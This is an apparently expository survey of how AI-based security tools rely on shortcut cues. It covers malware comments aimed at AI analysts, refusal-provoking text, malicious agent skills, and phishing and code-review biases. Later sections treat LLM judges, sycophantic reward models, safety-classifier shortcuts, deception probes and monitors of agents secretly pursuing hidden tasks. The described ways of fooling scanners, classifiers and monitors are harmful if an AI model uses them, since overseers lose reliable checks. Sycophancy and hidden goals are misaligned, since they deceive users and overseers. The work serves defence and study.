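FRUITSHELL's comment contains both an instruction and a false description of the script. A model that stops analysing a file because of an instruction in it is not relying on a shortcut, but a reassuring description would be a shortcut feature of the usual kind. Most comments in ordinary code describe the code more or less truthfully, so it is reasonable for a model trained on a lot of such code to rely on them. An attacker can exploit this even if the model never obeys instructions it finds in a file. Cloudflare's notices, which claimed that the code was safe, are also closer to false descriptions than to commands.

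The two effects need different fixes. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions inside the material it analyses, but this training does not teach the model to check whether a comment is true.

Cloudflare's tests in other languages suggest that learned associations play a part. When the researchers added 1,000 notices in Russian, one model's detection rate rose by 14 percentage points, and the model described the Russian comments as signs of social engineering. Two frontier models were more suspicious of Chinese and Arabic notices than of English ones, while some models were more trusting of Estonian. If the models had only been obeying or rejecting the notices, the language should have mattered only when they understood it less well. Poor understanding might explain the Estonian result but is less likely to explain the Russian and Chinese ones. An attacker can change the language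 of a comment without touching the malicious code. The suspicion also disadvantages honest programmers who write their comments in Russian.

### When the model gives no verdict

GuardBreaker can succeed by getting the model to refuse to answer, if the surrounding system blocks a file only when the model labels it malicious. Such a system lets the script through after a refusal, just as it would if the model had labeled it harmless.

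The effect is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of malicious files on which the model refuses to answer, *d* the share it detects among those it does answer on, and *h* the share that a further check detects among the refused files. Then

share of malicious files caught = (1 − r)·d + r·h

Suppose the model detects 90% of the malicious files it classifies, and attackers provoke a refusal on 30%. If the system lets refused files through, *h* is zero and it catches 63% of the malware. If a human analyst examines them and also detects 90%, the total returns to 90% with no change to the model. These figures are invented because nobody has published a refusal rate for GuardBreaker against a working scanner.

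In a system that passes files the model refuses to analyse, easily added text that provokes a refusal can determine the verdict. An attacker can use it in the same way as the licence text in the invented ransomware example. It is not a shortcut feature by the strict definition, because the refusal comes from the model's safety training, and requests for weapons have never been a sign of harmless software. Training on more malware would not help much, but the problem is easier to fix than a shortcut inside the model because the operator can change what happens after a refusal without changing the model.

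Two of the frontier models Cloudflare tested also sometimes refused or returned garbled text instead of answering in the required format when a script contained 1,000 or more notices. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its comparison of different shares of notices. This is reasonable for measuring a model's judgement, but it makes the published detection rates too high for any system that would let files with malformed answers pass.

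Failing open, or passing a file when a check does not work, is a common design choice. In April 2026, VirusTotal described a small community plugin that gives an AI agent VirusTotal's verdicts on the files it handles. By default, the agent carries on if it cannot reach VirusTotal. This default is meant for an unavailable service, not a refusal, and it prevents every network fault from stopping the agent's work. Failing open becomes a problem when an attacker can cause the failure at will by adding a comment to a file.

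Sending every refusal to a person closes this gap but takes time. Cisco Talos warned in an August 2026 newsletter that refusals can slow or even halt an investigation while the intruder carries on. ESET points out that an attacker could also aim to cause this delay. Refusals also happen without an attacker provoking them, because malware analysis involves material that models are trained to handle carefully. When Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

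The newsletter argues that security teams should therefore be able to set their own limits on what a model will do, and lift some of them when authorised. This would reduce accidental refusals and leave fewer opportunities for GuardBreaker. It would not help against embedded requests for a clean verdict, and a model with fewer safeguards needs stricter access controls. Whichever model it chooses, a team still has to decide how to handle files for which the model gives no answer.

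### Add-ons that are themselves instructions

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions on a computer, such as running commands and changing files. Users can extend many agents with skills, which are small packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. A malicious skill may contain instructions to download a program or copy passwords. Because some or all of the attack is in the text, a scanner that looks for known malicious code may find nothing. Google Cloud gives this as a reason for having a language model read such files.

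In February 2026, VirusTotal reported that Code Insight had analysed more than 3,016 skills for an agent called OpenClaw, and that hundreds had malicious characteristics. Some were careless, with insecure code or excessive permissions, but others were deliberate attacks. One user had published 314 skills, all malicious. One of these was presented as a tool for financial data and contained almost no code. No antivirus engine flagged it, but Code Insight identified it as malicious because the skill's setup instructions required users to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

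*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) examined 3,984 skills and confirmed malicious payloads in 76, or about 2%. VirusTotal's higher count, in the hundreds, is consistent with this result because it includes one very active publisher's skills and uses "malicious characteristics", a looser category than a confirmed payload.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, published in October 2026, follows an analysis of 35,878 skills, many more than its earlier work covered. UAC-0099 wanted the analyst's model to read its comment, whereas an attacker who writes a malicious skill needs the reviewer to miss the instructions and the agent to read them. This can work only if the reviewer and the agent read the file differently, for example because a person sees a formatted page while the agent receives the raw text. Giving the reviewing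 model exactly what the agent will receive would remove that difference.

Skills also make it harder to define what counts as a message to the analyst, because every skill is full of instructions to a language model and most of them are legitimate. A reviewing model must understand these instructions well enough to judge them, but must not follow any of them.

The instructions in a malicious skill can be conserved features. If a skill works by getting the agent to download a program, removing that instruction breaks the attack, whereas FRUITSHELL works just as well without its comment. A scanner that focuses on what the skill would make the agent do therefore relies on a feature the attacker has to keep, although the attacker can still phrase the instruction in many ways.

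### What defenders recommend

Fetterman advises defenders to build systems that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is the right aim, but instructing the model to do this cannot fully achieve it, because the warning and the malicious text reach the model through the same channel. Some of the protection therefore has to be outside the model.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis. This would have deleted the passages in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker without affecting the analysis of their code. It would not have worked on Skynet, a compiled program that kept its message in an ordinary string, and it does not help with skills, where the text itself needs checking. Cloudflare also suggests giving variables neutral names, so that a friendly name cannot influence the model, and asking whether a script is phishing or a proxy instead of whether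 it is abusive in general. Its most useful suggestion for detecting false descriptions is to compare a file's description of itself with what its code does. FRUITSHELL would fail this test because it contains no trace of the calculation it describes.

ESET advises that no single language model should decide alone that code is safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. It recommends combining several models with older methods and human judgement. Knostic's system gives VirusTotal's users such a second opinion on editor extensions. The person writing the comment would then have to mislead both models, although the two may share a weakness.

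Older methods remain valuable because many of them do not read comments. A behavioural detector that monitors FRUITSHELL records its connection to an attacker's computer regardless of the script's text about prime numbers. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, reports for the security company Palo Alto Networks that existing behavioural detection still stops malware written with AI. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, adds that only 12 of the 405 AI-linked samples in the company's analysis had reached computers in actual use. These findings concern malware made with AI rather than malware that carries text for AI analysts, and the company sells behavioural detection. Still, they suggest that malware can be caught even when it misleads a language model, if the model is one check among several. Older methods are not sufficient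 on their own either, since no antivirus engine flagged the financial-data skill.

The inserted text can also help defenders. Fetterman's group finds new samples by searching for such passages. Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. A reader can find it, but attackers can rephrase a passage endlessly, and a search for FRUITSHELL's exact words finds only the attackers who copied them. Harmless files can contain similar text, including instructions for coding assistants, test data for AI products and security reports that quote the malware.

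A detector that learned to treat these passages as proof of malice would be relying on a shortcut. The text predicts the label in a collection of recent malware, but no attack needs it, and its author can delete it in seconds. Fetterman's 84 samples are also a tiny part of all malware. It makes sense to investigate a script more closely if it contains text telling an AI to ignore it, but the absence of such text supports no conclusion.

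## Surface cues in language models that sort mail, code and alerts

A false comment can mislead a language model even if it contains no instruction. Clumsy English in an email, the name of a respected programmer, or a note that code has already passed a security check may also mislead it. Security teams now use language models to judge mail, source code and alerts, which contain many such cues.

There are good reasons to expect a language model to avoid the older detectors' shortcuts. Teams that use one for triage often give it only a written description of the task, without training it on labelled attacks. The model then cannot learn that a certain time-to-live value or sandbox file name goes with attacks in one data set. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a phishing detection method that gets its features by prompting a language model. These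 features remained useful as phishing mail changed, which the survey attributes to their capturing the sender's intent instead of the writing style.

A language model carries over associations from its general training. It tends to trust code comments, and it may also have learned that experienced engineers make fewer mistakes than beginners and that bad spelling suggests fraud. These associations are often right, but an attacker can add or remove the cues without changing the attack. The operator can also introduce a shortcut by telling the model what to look for.

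### Phishing mail

Rewording a phishing email removes many of the words that older filters rely on but leaves the deception intact. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (Thapa, Chahal and colleagues, 2025) compares how well GPT-4 and two older kinds of classifier handled reworded emails, though the figures appear to come from an earlier study it reviews.

| | Accuracy on original mail | Loss after simple rewording | Loss when the rewriter had examples to follow |
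|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.2% | 5.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |

GPT-4 was the most accurate throughout, and its accuracy fell by the fewest percentage points. But its error rate nearly quadrupled in the last test, from 1.5% to 5.7%, while the error rate of naive Bayes rose a little more than threefold. Rewording changes vocabulary, tone and sentence structure all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

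Smaller language models did much worse in Thapa and colleagues' own tests, with accuracies from 49% to 81%. Those tests may be unfair to them, because the messages were labelled as spam or legitimate, but the researchers asked the models whether each one was phishing or a scam. A model that correctly judged a spam advertisement to be neither would have been marked wrong.

Language models have had mixed results compared with older methods for detecting phishing websites. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), the best language model, a version of GPT, detected 93.86% of 19,131 real phishing sites, but older deep-learning detectors were better at recognising legitimate sites.

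*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) shows how an operator can create a shortcut. Eleven models judged 2,000 emails, half of them phishing, under ten system prompts, which are the standing instructions an operator gives a model. All the emails were synthetic. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, wrote the text of the phishing emails, which contained real phishing links. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it put efficiency first.

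Litvak then told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones.

In this collection, however, a match between the sender and link domains was an unusually good clue. The domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails but apparently in only 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails. Litvak had favoured phishing links on trusted services such as Google Docs and had not let senders pose as well-known domains, so most of the phishing emails had to have a mismatch. A one-line program that blocked every mismatch would have caught about 93% of the phishing and blocked 1.6% of the legitimate mail. GPT-4o-mini did no better. The destination port had been an equally misleading clue in the intrusion data sets.

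A phisher can make the sender's domain match the link's by registering one domain and using it for both. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails with matching domains. It also blocked 72% of 100 additional legitimate emails whose links led to a different domain, for example to a shared document or an online meeting.

Litvak also found that narrow instructions can make good detectors worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of the phishing under the six general prompts, but only 75.4% under a prompt that emphasised matching domains. However, the 94.6% overstates how well the model told phishing from legitimate mail, because under the general prompts it also blocked 81.2% of the legitimate mail.

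The language of a message may be a cue as well. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives the share of legitimate emails that three models wrongly flagged in four languages:

| | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

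The percentages imply only about 170 legitimate emails per language. The models may associate these languages with fraud, or they may understand them less well. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Some had similarly seen language models flag messages because of broken English or foreign-language phrasing. This harms honest senders, and a phisher can avoid it by having another language model correct the English.

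### Changing one cue at a time

A model's explanation of its verdict is not enough to establish which cue led to it, because the model can generate a convincing explanation whatever the cue was.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, checked such explanations by asking six models whether each of 497 source files contained a vulnerability. When a model correctly flagged a file, they compared its explanation with the change that had fixed the flaw. Under neutral instructions, between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the explanations pointed to the wrong problem. Even an accurate explanation does not show that the model ignored surface cues, because it might have missed the same flaw if the code's author had a different name.

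Litvak's models did name the cue they had used. Of the longer explanations for missed phishing emails, 98% were consistent with reliance on matching domains. But the prompt had told the models to use that cue. Without such an instruction, it takes an experiment to find out:

1. Collect malicious and harmless inputs whose correct labels are known.
2. Make two versions of each that differ in one cue, and check that the change leaves the attack or the program's behaviour intact.
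3. Give both versions to the model with the same instructions.
4. Count the inputs that the model flags only in the first version (b) and only in the second (c).

For n inputs, the net effect of the cue is (b − c)/n, and the share of verdicts that changed is (b + c)/n. Both numbers matter because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the first. Some verdicts will also change randomly between runs even if the cue has no effect, but these changes should go in both directions about equally often.

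In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) attributed the same 435 vulnerable functions first to a principal security engineer and then to a newly hired junior developer. GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on 28 functions, and it found 23 of these vulnerable only when they were attributed to the principal engineer. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Attributing the code to the principal engineer apparently made GPT 5.2 more careful or more suspicious, the opposite of what one might expect.

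Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 27 functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects of the author's name that nearly cancel out. Random variation would produce the same pattern, and only repeated runs on the same functions could distinguish the two explanations.

### Authors, assurances and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models with three kinds of cue. Besides the author, they varied whether the prompt stressed the benefits of avoiding false alarms or the danger of missing a flaw, and whether an earlier automated analysis had supposedly found the code safe or vulnerable. The table gives results for five of the models. A positive number means the model caught more vulnerable functions with the alarming version of the cue than with the reassuring one.

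| Difference in percentage points | Junior or senior author | Danger or benefit stressed | Earlier verdict vulnerable or safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

The middle column is the hardest to interpret because a shift there may just mean that the model adjusted to the operator's priorities. A person told that missed flaws do serious harm should also flag more doubtful cases.

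The researchers also tested the corrected versions of the same functions. When an alarming cue led the models to flag more of the vulnerable functions, the share of corrected functions they flagged rose by about the same number of percentage points. The cues made the models flag more code without making them better at detecting flaws.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the models were not using the cues sensibly, because a closer look at harmless code should not produce more alarms. But if junior developers really do write more vulnerable code, a detector that sensibly takes this into account will also flag more of their harmless code. The name attached to the code is still a shortcut in the sense used for older detectors, since the flaw does not depend on it and whoever submits the code may be able to change it.

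The models were also bad at detecting vulnerable code. Only about half of the functions they flagged were vulnerable, which is what guessing would achieve if half of all the functions were vulnerable. A cue can easily change a model's answer if the model detects little in the code to support either answer.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found an even larger effect when the prompt stated that a file did not have a particular type of vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files under neutral instructions but only 3.6% after this assurance. Even under neutral instructions, however, it barely distinguished vulnerable files from corrected ones, since it also flagged 96.8% of the corrected files. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%.

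Security teams often give a model true information of this kind, such as the output of an analysis tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied what happens when the tool is wrong. They tested eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions, with notes attached about specific operations in the code. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. The researchers compared each false note with a true one about the same operation, so the presence of a note alone could not explain the result.

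False assurances that code was safe reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. Apparently, a model tends to look for a check and find it when told that it is missing, but tends not to look when told that it is there. This asymmetry helps attackers, who want the model to classify vulnerable code as safe.

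Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having the model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy when given false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been due to chance.

### Comments, names and formatting

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that comments had much less influence. Eight models examined 100 short vulnerable programs in versions that differed only in their comments, some of which falsely claimed that the security team had approved the code. The false comments changed detection rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

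Thornton's flaws were probably easier to spot, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the others. Thornton wrote the test programs and confirmed that ordinary analysis tools could detect each flaw. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, the author's name had about half as much influence for flaws with a recognisable pattern as for flaws that required following the program's logic. Thornton also included no harmless programs, so a model that flagged nearly everything would have looked like an excellent detector. Liu and Gao point out that such a model can also look immune to alarming cues because it has no room to flag more.

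Cloudflare recommends removing comments from suspicious scripts before analysis, which would prevent the comments from affecting the result. *LLMxCPG* (2025) describes a vulnerability detector that ignores comments in this way. But when Thornton removed comments, the weaker models detected fewer flaws, presumably because accurate comments had helped them analyze the code.

Changes to the code itself can also affect a model's verdict, even if the program still behaves the same. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 kinds of such changes, including changes to spacing, comments and unused code, and found that they changed 49% of the verdicts of two older language models, VulBERTa and PLBART. The effect varies a lot among other models of that generation. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), reversing the conditions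 of if-statements reduced performance by 15.8% on average, but one model, UniXCoder, lost only 0.1% on average across four kinds of change.

Variable names may matter less than expected. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) asked four small models to predict a program's output. Renaming the variables slightly improved their answers, while writing out the program's loops step by step lowered their accuracy by 17 to 25 percentage points. The study tested understanding of code rather than security, and none of these three studies used the largest current models.

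In April 2026, researchers at the security company Elastic informally tested ways to stop Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, from working out how disguised programs functioned. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports that hidden instructions failed every time, but false clues about how the programs worked could mislead the model.

### Security alerts

There is less evidence about alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave language models 135 alerts from two data sets to sort into real attacks and false alarms. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified about 47 of the 55 real attacks but only 46 of the 80 false alarms, which suggests that it tends to classify alerts as real attacks. GPT-5 identified nearly all the false alarms and still did well on the real attacks.

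The experiment did not vary individual cues, so it cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini classified so many alerts as genuine. The alert wording alone may have led to this, or the model may have been unable to interpret the accompanying network data.

A manager in Thurner and colleagues' interviews said that a language model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. The invented detector at the start could not distinguish ransomware from a backup program for much the same reason. The model needed information about which transfers were scheduled. That information should come from the organisation's own records, because an intruder could also label stolen files as a backup.

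To test whether a model relies on a single surface cue when it triages alerts, researchers could change the name of a server or the severity label on an alert, leave the recorded activity alone, and count how many alerts the model then closes. None of the alert triage studies described here reports such a test.

### Advising, ranking or closing

The harm a shortcut does depends on how the model's verdict is used. If the model only advises, an analyst can still notice the mistake. If it ranks alerts, a real attack may wait too long at the bottom of the list. If it closes alerts automatically, nobody may ever look at the attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) explains that most alerts go through a first stage of triage, where someone closes them or passes them on, so a model that takes over this stage would make many of these decisions.

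Language models seem to play a mostly advisory role in security operations so far. Thurner and colleagues interviewed staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants used language models to write reports, summarise threat news and make sense of unfamiliar logs. Most wanted help with triage but did not want the model to take over, and they considered incident analysis too difficult for it.

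A field study of a single centre is consistent with this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 45 analysts sent 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. They most often wanted to understand a command (31%), followed by writing and editing text (22%).

The head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that a language model already handled part of the response to one kind of alert, raised when an account logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions companies that advertise AI agents for investigating alerts from start to finish. It also describes an older kind of learned system that automatically closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. There seems to be no public count of how many organisations let a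 language model close alerts without review.

Adoption of AI may be further along in code review. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite an industry report that AI helped review one in seven proposed code changes by late 2025. Some of these systems only comment for a human reviewer, while others run automatically and recommend accepting or rejecting the change.

The participants in Thurner and colleagues' study were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who had experience with language models, so they may not be typical. They worried most that analysts would come to rely on the model too much. Most would prefer too many alarms to too few, and GPT-4o-mini did raise too many in the alert test.

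A human reviewer is also less of a safeguard if the review becomes a formality. One manager expected analysts to skip a check because the model had been right so far, then skip it again, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted they did not always check the model's answers.

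## AI systems that judge and monitor other AI systems

Language models also review the work of other AI systems, which produce more text and take more actions than people can check. These overseers count as detectors here because each turns an input into a score or a label, and they also rely on shortcuts. The four main kinds differ in what they read.

LLM judges and reward models read a question and one or more answers. A judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade the answers or pick the better one. A reward model is a network that scores each answer. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, then use its scores to train another model. Safety classifiers, also called guards, label users' prompts, a model's answers, or both as harmful or harmless. Monitors read an AI agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down before acting, or both while it works. A probe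 is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, whose features are a model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text) rather than the text itself.

### Length and formatting in judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on pairs of answers that a fair judge should have called a tie. In some pairs, one answer had formatting such as headings and lists and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long. The bias towards a feature is

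b = P(judge prefers the answer with the feature) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Preferring the formatted answer is not always a mistake, because formatting can make an answer easier to read. The length scores come from 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs and could be due to chance.

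The judges were reliable in two respects. The order of the answers had little effect, with a bias of at most 0.04, although earlier studies had found a strong effect. When the shorter answer was cut off, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they were not just rewarding length. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

Asking the same judge twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, removes the effect of order but not a preference for formatting. Using several judges does not help if they share the preference, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. In that study, AI judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated with the raw length of its answers at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters, who apparently made more allowance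 for long answers that needed to be long.

Judges may also favour their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, found that the judges tended to give their own answers higher marks. This is hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a judge's own text may really be better. When Soumik had judges compare answers from Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family.

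### Reward models that favour agreement

Reward models can learn to favour answers that agree with the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which the user states something false. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. For a significant share of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

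Agreement is a natural shortcut because users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them. This also makes the shortcut hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to suppress it inside reward models, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

The same difficulty arises with length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the correlation between reward and length reflects real content, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. But researchers can still make a reward model much less sensitive to length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes one whose average score for good answers to mathematics problems hardly changed with their length.

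### Trigger words and refusals in safety classifiers

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) traced a shortcut in safety classifiers to synthetic training data. In the training set of WildGuard, a widely used classifier, harmless prompts are typically questions and harmful ones commands. The researchers added words typical of harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones. WildGuard then wrongly accepted up to 20 of them, so it still caught at least 97%. Another classifier, NemoGuard, wrongly accepted up to 135. Their published detection rates imply that, without the added words, WildGuard would have missed about 5 and NemoGuard about 40.

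Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the effect of individual words from WildGuard's score. They shuffled the words in each prompt to destroy its meaning, then used the resulting score to estimate what the words alone contributed. Correcting for words typical of harmful prompts raised the share of flagged prompts that were harmful from 69.2% to 75.0%, but reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words typical of harmless prompts had the opposite effects. The shortcut had also been preventing errors, as the licence text did in the invented ransomware example.

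Classifiers that read a model's answers can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat a refusal as a sign that an answer is harmless, even if the answer goes on to give the harmful information. They can learn this because developers often collect harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,651 refusals among the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, the data used to train WildGuard, all of them labelled harmless.

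To test this, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to each of 282 harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted an answer as lost if any of them changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. They repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals for comparison. The table gives results for five of the nine classifiers, as percentages of all the harmful answers.

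| Classifier | Caught before the change | Lost with a refusal | Lost with another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner, small | 74.1 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner, large | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 64.9 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard missed more than half of the answers it had previously caught. The two Nemotron classifiers missed few more answers with added refusals than with other added sentences. They were trained on data from Aegis2, a collection that includes 5,200 safe answers added to show more varied ways of handling harmful requests, such as explaining the danger or offering other help. This suggests that better data prevents the shortcut, but the classifiers also differ in other ways, and nobody trained the same network on both kinds of data.

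Feng and colleagues also repaired seven trained classifiers by switching off the internal components most involved in the shortcut, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. The average loss fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy on unaltered answers hardly changed, and the classifiers still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. This shortcut was therefore much easier to separate from useful evidence than the trigger words had been.

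Another approach is to make the shortcut useless during training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs harmful texts with harmless ones that contain the same sensitive words, often written from the point of view of a scholar or a defender. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of prompts with alarming words, such as a student asking how not to "bomb" a test. But XSTest may be easy for this classifier because it was trained on WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard. Tasawong and colleagues found that XSTest's harmless prompts use much the same vocabulary as that data, and that WildGuard itself does well on them.

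### Probes that follow the wording

Activations contain information that the text does not show, but they also encode the wording, the topic and the instructions. A probe can learn any of these if they predict the label.

Researchers usually measure probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing key words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious prompts from 1.0 to below 0.10. If the probes had only lost their evidence, their AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, so the altered prompts must still have contained cues that misled them.

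Deception probes that look strong on data like their training data are also sometimes unreliable on new data, according to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that deception takes several forms that a single probe cannot cover well. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each form improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results.

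*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of what these probes detect. The researchers asked three language models factual questions, once in their ordinary assistant role and once as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well.

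In that test, however, every false answer followed an instruction to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction. In another test, they asked simple questions that specified an answer format, then compared a correct answer in the wrong format with a wrong answer in the requested format. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

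| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, a large set of paired true and false answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

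Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the last test, and the eighth passed it but got every comparison wrong in another test. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since its training data included cases where obeying meant answering falsely. Its 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because it was not trained on role-play of that kind. The researchers expect other misleading cues to remain. On a different language model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for known cues almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on role-play under the same instruction.

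The DolusChat probe had the most training data of the eight but the lowest score on the obedience test, so more data alone does not protect a probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used even more data, 163,016 conversations, but also drew them from 28 varied sources and ensured that neither length nor the number of messages revealed the label. Its best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of agent recordings in which some agents secretly pursued a second task. The probes also distinguished a model's false denial of a hidden goal from the same denial given by an honest model, which no reader could do from the text alone.

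These are the strongest results for any of the probes described here, but they come from artificial cases, because the researchers had told the agents to pursue the second task. In the test with identical denials, one probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If lies were as rare as intrusions are in network traffic, nearly all of the probe's alarms would be false at that rate.

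### Monitors of actions and reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's actions has one advantage over a judge or a safety classifier, which is that actions are a conserved feature. An agent cannot delete a file without issuing a command that deletes it, although the command may look like ordinary work. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, text monitors that read only actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976, almost as high as the probes. The comparison excluded some strong models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because too many requests to them were blocked. A monitor that returns no verdict poses the same problem as a malware scanner that rejects a file without analysing it.

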